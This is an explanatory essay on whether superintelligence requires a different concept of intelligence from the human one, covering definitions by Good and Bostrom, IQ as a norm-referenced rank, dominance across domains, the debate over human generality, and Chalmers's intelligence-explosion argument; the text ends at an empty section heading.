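# Does superintelligence need a different notion of intelligence from the one used for human minds?

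## What superintelligence means and how human intelligence is tested

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about such minds since the 1960s, usually with computers in mind, and several AI companies now name superintelligence as their goal. Most of the debate concerns how soon it might arrive and what it would do. A prior question is what "intelligence" means here. Nearly everything psychologists know about measuring intelligence comes from ranking people against other people, and it is unclear whether a notion built for that purpose can describe a mind that outranks everyone.

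### Definitions of superintelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest definition of superintelligence still in regular use. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition doesn't include a test that the machine would have to pass. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Much of the paper is about the brain. Good tried to explain memory and meaning through "subassemblies", a modification of an earlier theory about groups of nerve cells that act together, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

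Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a definition that many later writers adapted. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically every" is a little more lenient than Good's "all", but wisdom and social skills widen the range beyond what most people would call intellectual activity. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, allowing for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time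 conversation.

Bostrom has changed his definition over the years. In a piece for the website Edge, he wrote of a "general intelligence" that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public, he settled on an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version replaces "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which an observer can check, and "the best human brains" with "humans". In a later chapter, Bostrom restores the comparison with the best current minds and concedes that the definition is still vague.

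To reduce the vagueness, he distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates all three using Einstein: a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour, a team of people at Einstein's level, and the gap between Einstein and a person with an intellectual disability.

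Existing notions of intelligence cover differences in speed and numbers fairly well. If a machine does in an hour what takes a physicist ten years, most of the difference can be measured in time. Differences in quality are harder to measure. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) mentions a distinction between "weak" superintelligence, roughly a human-level mind sped up, and a "strong" kind that is also qualitatively better. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review excerpted in the discussion guide *Superintelligence 8*, took Bostrom to mean that a supercomputer would exceed a person in intelligence by as much as a person exceeds a mouse, not just by as much as Einstein exceeds the rest of us. Davis doubted that so large a gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The comparison also raises a problem of measurement. Einstein belongs somewhere on the human scale, but a mouse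 has no IQ because nobody can give it the test and no reference group includes it.

None of these definitions explains what intelligence is. Each uses the word without defining it, or substitutes a near-synonym, and adds a comparison with people. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that the biggest problem with the 2014 book's argument is how little attention Bostrom gave to the nature of intelligence. This criticism is fair up to a point, but a definition by performance is a reasonable place to start when specialists disagree about the underlying trait, and it at least shows readers what would count as evidence.

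"Superintelligence" recently acquired a broader official meaning in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, as Dickey noted the next day in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the clause that applies the new term to whatever the US Code already counts as artificial intelligence, namely a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes a program that recommends films. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model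 at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Superintelligence in the order's sense has existed for decades, and only the comparative sense used by Good and Bostrom raises a difficulty about human scales.

### What psychologists found in people's test scores

The modern study of intelligence rests on a finding that the English psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Spearman collected schoolchildren's results in several subjects, measured their ability to tell musical pitches apart, and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the others. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no such relation. In his best-known set of six measures, Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even the weakest pair, pitch discrimination and music, correlated at 0.40.

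Researchers have since found the same thing in almost every varied set of mental tests given to a broad sample of people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, whether the task involves vocabulary, mental arithmetic or rotating shapes in the mind. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The correlations could have been negative, as they might be in a species where time spent getting good at words came at the expense of skill with shapes.

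Spearman proposed that every test draws on one common factor, which he called *g*, and on something specific to that test. Suppose that each test has a loading, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly its scores depend on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings:

*r*₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

The usual analysis of Spearman's six measures gives Classics a loading of about 0.96 and French about 0.88. The product of these loadings is 0.84, close to the observed correlation of 0.83. For pitch discrimination (0.67) and music (0.65), the product is 0.44 and the observed correlation is 0.40. The six loadings come close to reproducing all fifteen correlations between the measures, which is why a single factor looked like a discovery and not just a convenient average.

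In modern test batteries, *g* accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, or spread, in scores between people. If everybody had the same scores, there would be no variance, no correlations and no *g*, however intelligent they were. Researchers therefore cannot extract *g* from one person's answers alone.

The positive manifold also does not prove that human minds contain a single thing corresponding to *g*. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations can arise when each test draws on a random selection of many small, independent abilities, because any two tests then share some of them. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, offered another explanation, in which separate abilities boost one another's growth during childhood. Psychologists still argue about these explanations but agree much more about the correlations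 themselves. Minds built or raised differently might produce different correlations.

About half of the variance remains once *g* has taken its share, and much of it falls into clusters. Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from the crystallised kind that comes from learning. His student John Horn added further abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model merges their work. Its list of broad abilities changes a little with each revision, but the main entries are these:

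| Broad ability | What a typical task requires |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | finding the rule in an unfamiliar series of figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge | defining words, answering general questions |
| Working memory | repeating a string of digits backwards |
| Learning and retrieval | recalling a story later, naming many animals in a minute |
| Visual processing | rotating shapes in the mind |
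| Auditory processing | telling similar sounds apart |
| Processing speed | crossing out matching symbols against the clock |
| Reaction and decision speed | pressing the right key when a light appears |
| Quantitative knowledge | solving problems with school mathematics |
| Reading and writing | understanding a passage, spelling |

Compared with Bostrom's definition, the list lacks general wisdom and includes social skill at most on the margins, where some psychologists have proposed adding emotional intelligence. A less obvious gap arises because the tests are meant to rank people, so test makers discard items that every healthy adult passes, such as recognising a chair from an odd angle. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a chapter-by-chapter guide to Bostrom's book, highlights his remark that board games and other tasks people thought demanding turned out to be easy for AI, while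 identifying objects and other seemingly easy tasks turned out to be hard. Human tests sample heavily from what people find difficult and give little credit for abilities that everyone has, some of which a machine might lack.

### IQ as a rank

An IQ score combines results on a set of such tasks into one number. The publisher first gives the test to a norm group, a sample that resembles the wider population at each age. The norm group for the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most common tests, had 2,200 people. The publisher then ranks each raw total among people of the same age and converts the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of their age group is one standard deviation above the mean and scores 115. Someone who does better than 97.7 per cent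 is two standard deviations above and scores 130.

This makes IQ a norm-referenced score, which gives a person's standing in a reference population rather than an absolute amount of intelligence. The scale has no zero at which intelligence is absent, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. Test makers also chose to fit scores to a bell curve, so the step from 130 to 145 may not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 100 to 115. The reference point changes over time as well. James Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans' performance on IQ tests had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. The average score stayed at 100 because publishers reset it with each new norm group.

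People who talk about superintelligence often assume a much richer scale than IQ. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Such a comparison requires a scale with a fixed unit and a true zero. IQ has neither, so Wang's figure must either refer to some other quantity, perhaps speed or output, or be a figure of speech.

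Rank has a further limit, and it matters more for machines. The size of the population fixes the highest score that anyone can hold. Take all 8 billion people now alive, assume that their scores follow the bell curve exactly, and look for the point that only one of them reaches. It lies about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean:

100 + 15 × 6.3 ≈ 195

An IQ of 200 would correspond to one person in about 76 billion, which is more people than are alive today. Actual tests stop well below this. The Wechsler scale ends at 160, a level that roughly one person in 31,600 should reach. A norm group of 2,200 will usually include no such person, so the highest scores already depend on the assumed shape of the score distribution.

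Suppose a machine beats the best living person on every task in the battery. A norm-referenced score can record only that it ranks above all 8 billion people, so a second machine that beats the first by a wide margin gets the same score. One could add machines to the reference population to tell the two apart, but then each machine's score would depend on how many others people had built and tested.

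The formula can still produce scores far above the human range. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. He thought the score would not show what the AI could do, or even that it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because a collection of special-purpose programs might solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency and manage little else. The score is certainly meaningless as a rank. It lies almost 424 standard deviations above the mean, and the bell curve would place one person there only in a population whose size takes nearly 39,000 digits to write out.

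Bostrom's worry about special-purpose programs is unrelated to high scores and would apply even to a machine with an IQ of 100. A test is useful because its results are evidence of a construct, the unobserved trait it is meant to measure, and therefore of performance elsewhere. This inference works well in people. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found that a general factor in their test scores at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their examination results at 16. But this evidence comes from human children, so it doesn't show that a machine that can complete a series of figures can also learn French.

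### Three readings of the question

Someone who asks whether superintelligence needs a different notion of intelligence may only mean that the human scale is too short. On this reading, intelligence is the same thing in a superintelligence as in people, and existing kinds of test would detect it. Psychologists would just need harder items and a unit that keeps its meaning above an IQ of 195, where there are no more people to count. This reading fits a speed superintelligence best.

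A stronger claim is that superintelligence requires a new measure of intelligence but not a new concept. Mercury boils at 357 °C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure the temperature of a furnace, however long its tube, but a furnace is still hotter than a sickroom in the ordinary sense. Likewise, "intelligence" might mean the same thing in people and machines, something like the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, even if IQ tests can estimate it only in people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, which scores any agent by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, is an attempt at a measure that applies to both. Other researchers use psychologists' statistical methods to look for a *g* factor in the scores of AI models.

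The most radical reading is that the concept of intelligence itself must change. Human abilities tend to occur together, and we rely on this when we call one person more intelligent than another. If we hear that someone is brilliant at physics, we expect them to be able to follow a legal argument too. If a superintelligence's abilities did not occur together in this way, or if its successes came from processes that nobody would call understanding, a better test would not settle how intelligent it was, because people would first have to decide what they meant by the question.

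## Whether exceeding every human requires a single scale of intelligence

Some philosophers expect AI systems to be similarly strong in some abilities and weak in others, and they conclude that nobody should try to rank minds by intelligence. Even if they are right, "more intelligent than every human" can still be meaningful, because the usual definitions of superintelligence mostly don't require a single scale.

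### The case against a linear scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. In this model, AI advances along the line from narrow AI, which can do only a few kinds of task, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of task, to superintelligence. People who talk about an intelligence explosion often assume the same line, since intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity.

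Much of their criticism concerns "human level", the point that anchors the rest of the line. It shifts, because people stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines acquire it, as happened with chess. It is also vague. A researcher could list every type of cognitive task, weight each one, and combine a system's scores, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56 on this Model X, but some Model Y, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a real model of this kind. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, gives each one 10 per cent of the total and counts 100 per cent as AGI. Equal weights reward breadth, which is a sensible aim, but nothing about minds in general makes mathematics worth a tenth of intelligence.

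Chilson and Schwitzgebel also find the human standard arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so AGI could be measured against them instead. Task lists written by people tend to favour what people do well. We pick up languages easily, but we have little working memory, read and calculate slowly, and can't detect electric fields in water. Most of our plans would also fail immediately in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

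These problems would matter less if a single measurable capacity explained good performance everywhere, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Since nobody has a privileged list or weighting of these goals and environments, any single score for intelligence is an artificial composite.

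To support this, they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divided human intelligence into several separate kinds, and they call the correlations among human skills poor. This is the weakest part of their paper, because the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. But their argument doesn't depend on Gardner. Even if abilities correlate in people, they may not correlate in machines, and researchers who apply factor analysis to the scores of AI models treat whether they do as an empirical question.

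### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the single scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. The more an intelligence resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it, the more familiar it is. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and AI is stranger than both because it shares neither our biology nor our evolutionary history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single domain. They cite image classifiers that work well on most pictures but mislabel some that no human would get wrong. Neither a bizarre mistake like this nor an excellent IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

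They started from the work of another philosopher, Schneider (2024), who uses "savant system" in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* for an AI with extreme abilities and significant deficits relative to people. Her examples are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they also invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. Newer models have fewer of these faults than the ones she described, but her argument still holds if their abilities are somewhat uneven. She calls both savant systems and superintelligences "hyperintelligent", so by her definition hyperintelligence already exists.

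Schneider mainly argues against the idea that AI must become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. What she calls "strict AGI" is a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. To turn a chatbot into one, engineers would have to fix its deficits and also dumb down its strengths, which nobody has a reason to do. A savant system could therefore lose its deficits one by one and become superintelligent without ever passing for human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is compatible with a single scale, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark somewhere. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

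### Dominance

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It requires a mind to do better than people in virtually all domains, which is close to a relation called dominance. One agent dominates another if it does better in every domain being compared. A judge can check this one domain at a time, without adding up the results.

Suppose there are five domains, and the best human performance in each counts as 1. Two machines score as follows:

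| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Domain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |

Now choose any weights *w*₁ to *w*₅ for the domains, as long as none is negative and they sum to 1. A's lead over the best human is

2*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 3*w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅

Every coefficient is at least 1, so the lead is at least 1 whatever the weights are. Model X and Model Y may give A different totals, but both must put A ahead of us. The same goes for more complicated formulas, provided that better performance in a domain always raises the total.

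A and B are harder to compare. With equal weights, A averages 2.6 and B averages 8.06. If the fifth domain has a weight of *w* and the other four share the rest equally, A's total is 2.75 − 0.75*w* and B's is 10 − 9.7*w*, so B stays ahead until the fifth domain carries about 81 per cent of the weight. This lead depends on using an ordinary average. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, penalises low scores much more, giving A 2.4 and B only 1.34. If a single weakness is fatal, so that only the lowest score counts, B falls below the human as well.

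Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that, until somebody picks a formula, there is no fact about whether B, a savant system, is more intelligent than A, or even than us. Their argument doesn't apply to A. They propose dropping the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but the lack of a common scale is no reason to drop superintelligence. They also doubt that anything like A will exist, because they expect people to keep some areas of strength as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. This forecast is less secure than it looks. A different architecture makes a different profile likely, but A's profile is also uneven, and its lowest score is still twice the best human score.

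Dominance also depends only on who did better within each domain, so one column could hold chess ratings and another exam marks. Stretching or squeezing a column without changing its order would change the weighted totals, but A would still dominate the human. Norm-referenced scores don't measure how much intelligence somebody has, but they are enough to show dominance, which requires only a rank above every living person in each domain.

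*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a definition of this kind in an economic model where people and AI systems form firms. Each worker has a score for every productive skill and another for coordination with colleagues. An AI is supercompetent if it beats every human in each productive skill, and superintelligent if it dominates the "convex hull" of human capabilities, the set of all average profiles that a team of people could have. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so an AI that beats every person at everything also beats every such profile.

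Their main example shows how much easier it is to beat people's overall scores one at a time than to beat a team or to beat each person at every skill. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. If competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, each specialist gets 1.8. An AI that scores 4 in both skills gets 4, so it looks more than twice as competent as any of them. But a coder and a writer together average 5 in both skills, which gives them a competence of 5 and beats the AI. The AI also doesn't dominate either specialist, because each is far better than it at one skill. To dominate both, it would need more than 9 in both skills, which no person in the example has. Similarly, the "best human" in the table above would normally be five different people.

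Some definitions require less. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) counts an AI as superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, never does worse in any, and uses a strategy that experts don't judge to be below average. A machine that won at one game and tied with people at everything else could qualify, though it would fall far short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

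### Which domains, and how many of them

Dominance depends on a list of domains, and the list can't include everything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, over a broad enough class of environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The result holds because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does. A superintelligence therefore can't dominate a person across all conceivable environments, or even a program that always presses the same button, because in some environments that button is the right one. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" rules out such cases, but someone still has to decide whose interests count.

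"Virtually all" is looser than it sounds. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) follows Good and requires superiority in every intellectual domain, so one exception disqualifies a machine. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses Bostrom's wording and illustrates it with a hypothetical system that exceeds human performance in all but three of 20 domains. Such counts depend on how finely the domains are divided, even when the machine's abilities stay the same. B beats the best human in four domains out of five, or 80 per cent. Splitting each of its four strong domains into five parts gives B 20 wins out of 21, or 95 per cent. Splitting only the weak domain into five gives it four out of nine. Psychologists can defend their division of abilities by pointing to clusters in people's scores, but a machine's scores might cluster differently.

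The importance of the exceptions matters as well as their number. Most people would call a machine superintelligent if it surpassed us at everything except wine tasting, but they might not if the exception were planning. Deciding which exceptions to allow means weighing domains against each other, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection still applies. But it is much narrower than before, because a full ranking of minds needs a weight for every domain, whereas this decision concerns only the few in which the machine falls short.

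The best-known attempt to make such definitions usable is *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). It classifies systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, and a system that is both superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

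Morris and colleagues assign a general system a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. They left open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master and whether any are required. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks. They also thought that an ASI might do things no human can do, such as talking with animals, and would outperform everyone on those tasks by default.

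*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the explicit treatment of generality but finds that the step from human percentiles to levels needs to be specified further. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to classifying every system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

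It is also statistically difficult to show that a system exceeds every human. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest profiling each system across ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, by the percentage of a representative sample of educated adults it beats in each. They discuss a system at the 99th percentile in all ten. A stronger test would compare the system with the best person in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The best of a few thousand volunteers may be far below the best in the world. Worldwide competition makes the best chess player easy to identify, but no such competition exists for abilities like knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

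### How much better, and than whom

The top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme records that a system outperforms everyone, but not by how much. A very high IQ score has the same limitation. Bostrom's definition ("greatly") and Good's ("far surpass") require a system to exceed humans by a wide margin, and measuring that margin requires something to count.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To make this more definite, the paper compares an ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group and work perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, it would get further on the problem in one year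 than people would in hundreds of thousands of person-years.

They compare the machine with collectives because the line between one AI and many is hard to draw. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, and comparing all of them with one physicist would be odd. Human groups also achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone. In Imas and colleagues' model, six coders produce 5.0 units each in one firm and 3.6 each when working alone. Bostrom refused to call companies superintelligent because they are worse than a single brain at tasks such as conversation. Genewein and colleagues deal with such tasks by letting humanity choose its best team for each one, which may be a group of any size or one outstanding person.

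The 2010 cut-off also keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard relative to human performance would otherwise keep rising. When Good wrote of "any man however clever" in 1965, the cleverest mathematician had no laptop or internet, so the same words describe a higher standard today. In the extreme case, no machine could ever pass without a cut-off, because people could always build an ASI first and let it do the task.

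Genewein and colleagues considered a definition not tied to a date, called "human obsolescence", under which an ASI is a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it might be a much harder standard to meet if people can keep using AI to amplify their own abilities. They also thought it invites misunderstanding, since even a machine that needs no help with its thinking needs people for its output to be useful and worthwhile to them.

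| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | On what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| Morris and colleagues | every human | most cognitive tasks | any margin |
| Imas and colleagues | every average profile that a human team can have | every capability in the model | any margin |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | virtually all tasks | also about ten times faster |

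Nobody can run the experiment in the last row, but the record of past attempts on a problem can serve as a rough substitute. If a whole research field failed to solve a problem in ten years and a machine then solves it in a month, the machine has plausibly passed the test for that problem. *From AGI to ASI* mentions AI results that may come close, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The substitute works best in fields with famous open problems and clear solutions, and it is little help in judging teaching or diplomacy. Still, the definition gives "greatly" a meaning in each domain without a unit of intelligence common to all of them.

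### Whether people are general either

These definitions treat human abilities as the model of generality. In December 2025, two AI researchers argued publicly about whether human abilities should be the model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's most prominent AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

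LeCun and three colleagues then argued at length, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. We find walking and seeing easy because our ancestors needed them, and chess hard because they didn't. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that easily beats him. People can specialise in medicine or plumbing, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, and they don't notice the tasks outside it. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) had already argued that people aren't general intelligences because there are tasks that no human can learn.

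Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do well in every computable environment. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so it can in principle learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and jumbo jets.

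Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general, because with finite time, memory and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but Hassabis had already conceded most of it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether "general" should describe what a system can learn with unlimited resources or what it can learn with the resources it has. Hassabis uses the first sense, which is very broad. An old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program, so generality in this sense wouldn't distinguish a person from a superintelligence. If he is right about brains, a superintelligence would differ from us in how quickly and how well it learns, not in what it could learn in principle. That favours extending the human notion of intelligence over replacing it.

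The objection from LeCun's side doesn't rule out superintelligence, though it might seem more serious. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best for every problem, and argue that a system that divides limited energy among many tasks will lose to specialists. In their words, the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't fold our laundry. But this argument only compares systems with similar resources. A general system may well lose to a specialised program at predicting the shapes of proteins and still beat every human at it, because it can use far more memory and energy than a brain does. The theorem doesn't prevent such a system from outperforming people in the domains that interest them.

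Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal is also a dominance claim. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. Unlike Bostrom's definition, it credits a system with what it could learn as well as what it can already do. They propose to measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Speed, unlike IQ, has a proper unit and a true zero, but comparing systems across several skills still requires weights. One machine might learn Finnish in an hour and plumbing in a year, and another the reverse. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so they face the same questions as everyone else about which domains to include.

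### Whether people and machines do the same tasks

Dominance assumes that both agents are attempting the same thing, though it doesn't need a common scale. Intelligence pluralism, as described by Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, denies even this assumption. It treats intelligence as many capacities that depend on their context and have no common measure, while intelligence realism treats it as a single universal capacity. Most researchers never state which view they hold, and many fall somewhere in between.

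Realists and pluralists interpret the navigation of desert ants differently. An ant finds its way home across featureless sand by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions, a method that would work very badly in a forest. Realists say that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways. Pluralists say that path planning exists only in the observer's description, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different agents in different environments. If so, nobody can say that a machine is better than a person at a task, because the two have no task in common.

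Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism this strong. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and researchers would do better to talk about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. Realism is less rigid than the linear model, since a realist can accept that different systems are best under different limits on time and memory, and that no complete ranking exists.

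The pluralist objection has little force for many tasks, because people define success by an outcome. A chess program and a grandmaster may work in entirely different ways, but both win by checkmate, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The objection is stronger for general wisdom and social skills, two items on Bostrom's 1998 list. People disagree about who is wise, and they value a friend's advice partly because it comes from someone who has lived a human life. A machine can't surpass everyone in wisdom until people agree on what would count as doing better, and harder tests wouldn't produce that agreement.

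## The notion of intelligence used in arguments about catastrophic risk

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the best-known argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together they suggest that a machine nobody can stop might pursue a goal incompatible with our survival. The argument is valid only if both premises rely on the same notion of intelligence.

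### The intelligence explosion

The usual support for the first premise is the intelligence explosion, which Good inferred from the fact that designing machines is an intellectual activity. If people designed a machine that surpassed them at this too, it could design a better machine than any they can design, and therefore a better machine than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

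This inference depends only on the machine's ability to design AI. A machine that was better than everyone at that could start the same series even if it was hopeless at poetry and diplomacy. AI systems already do some design work without surpassing people at everything. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of chips in production.

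Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow also depends on the improvements not shrinking too quickly. If every machine is 10 per cent better at design than the one before, design ability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent, however many generations follow.

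Chalmers (2010) made this assumption explicit in *The Singularity*. His "proportionality thesis" holds that any rise in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportional rise in its skill at designing other intelligent systems. He judged intelligence only by what a system does, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Because some people deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that it applies to machines, he also gave a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence.

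This version replaces intelligence with two capacities. *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and *H* is any capacity that we care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning. For any system *x*, let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* that *x* can build into another system. The argument assumes that we can build a system with more *G* than we have. It also assumes that, among our successors, a system with twice as much *G* as another has at least twice as much *G*′, and likewise for every other ratio. Call ourselves AI₀ and the first improved system AI₁, and let δ be the ratio of *G*(AI₁) to *G*(AI₀), which is greater than 1. If every system builds the best successor it can, then after *n* generations

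*G*(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × *G*(AI₀)

and *G* grows without limit, or at least until something such as a shortage of energy intervenes. If a high enough level of *G* always brings a high level of *H*, then *H* explodes too.

The last condition can depend on assumptions about human intelligence. Chalmers warned that the correlations between people's abilities may not hold in machines, and he expected calculation to keep up with *G* better than wisdom would. He also pointed out that the argument needs the correlation to hold only within some type of system that we can build, and that *G* may bring the ability to *create* systems with *H* even if it doesn't bring *H* itself. For example, a program with no social skills might still write one that has them.

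Chalmers's version still requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, because "proportionate" has no meaning without them. He conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. IQ doesn't provide the required scale because it has no true zero. Efficiency is a better candidate. Genewein and colleagues report that the amount of computation needed to match the best image classifier of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year. Computation has a unit and a zero, so a threefold reduction means the same thing in any year. Efficiency measures the results of design work rather than a designer's ability, but the argument is about an explosion in results.

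### Objections to intelligence as a growing quantity

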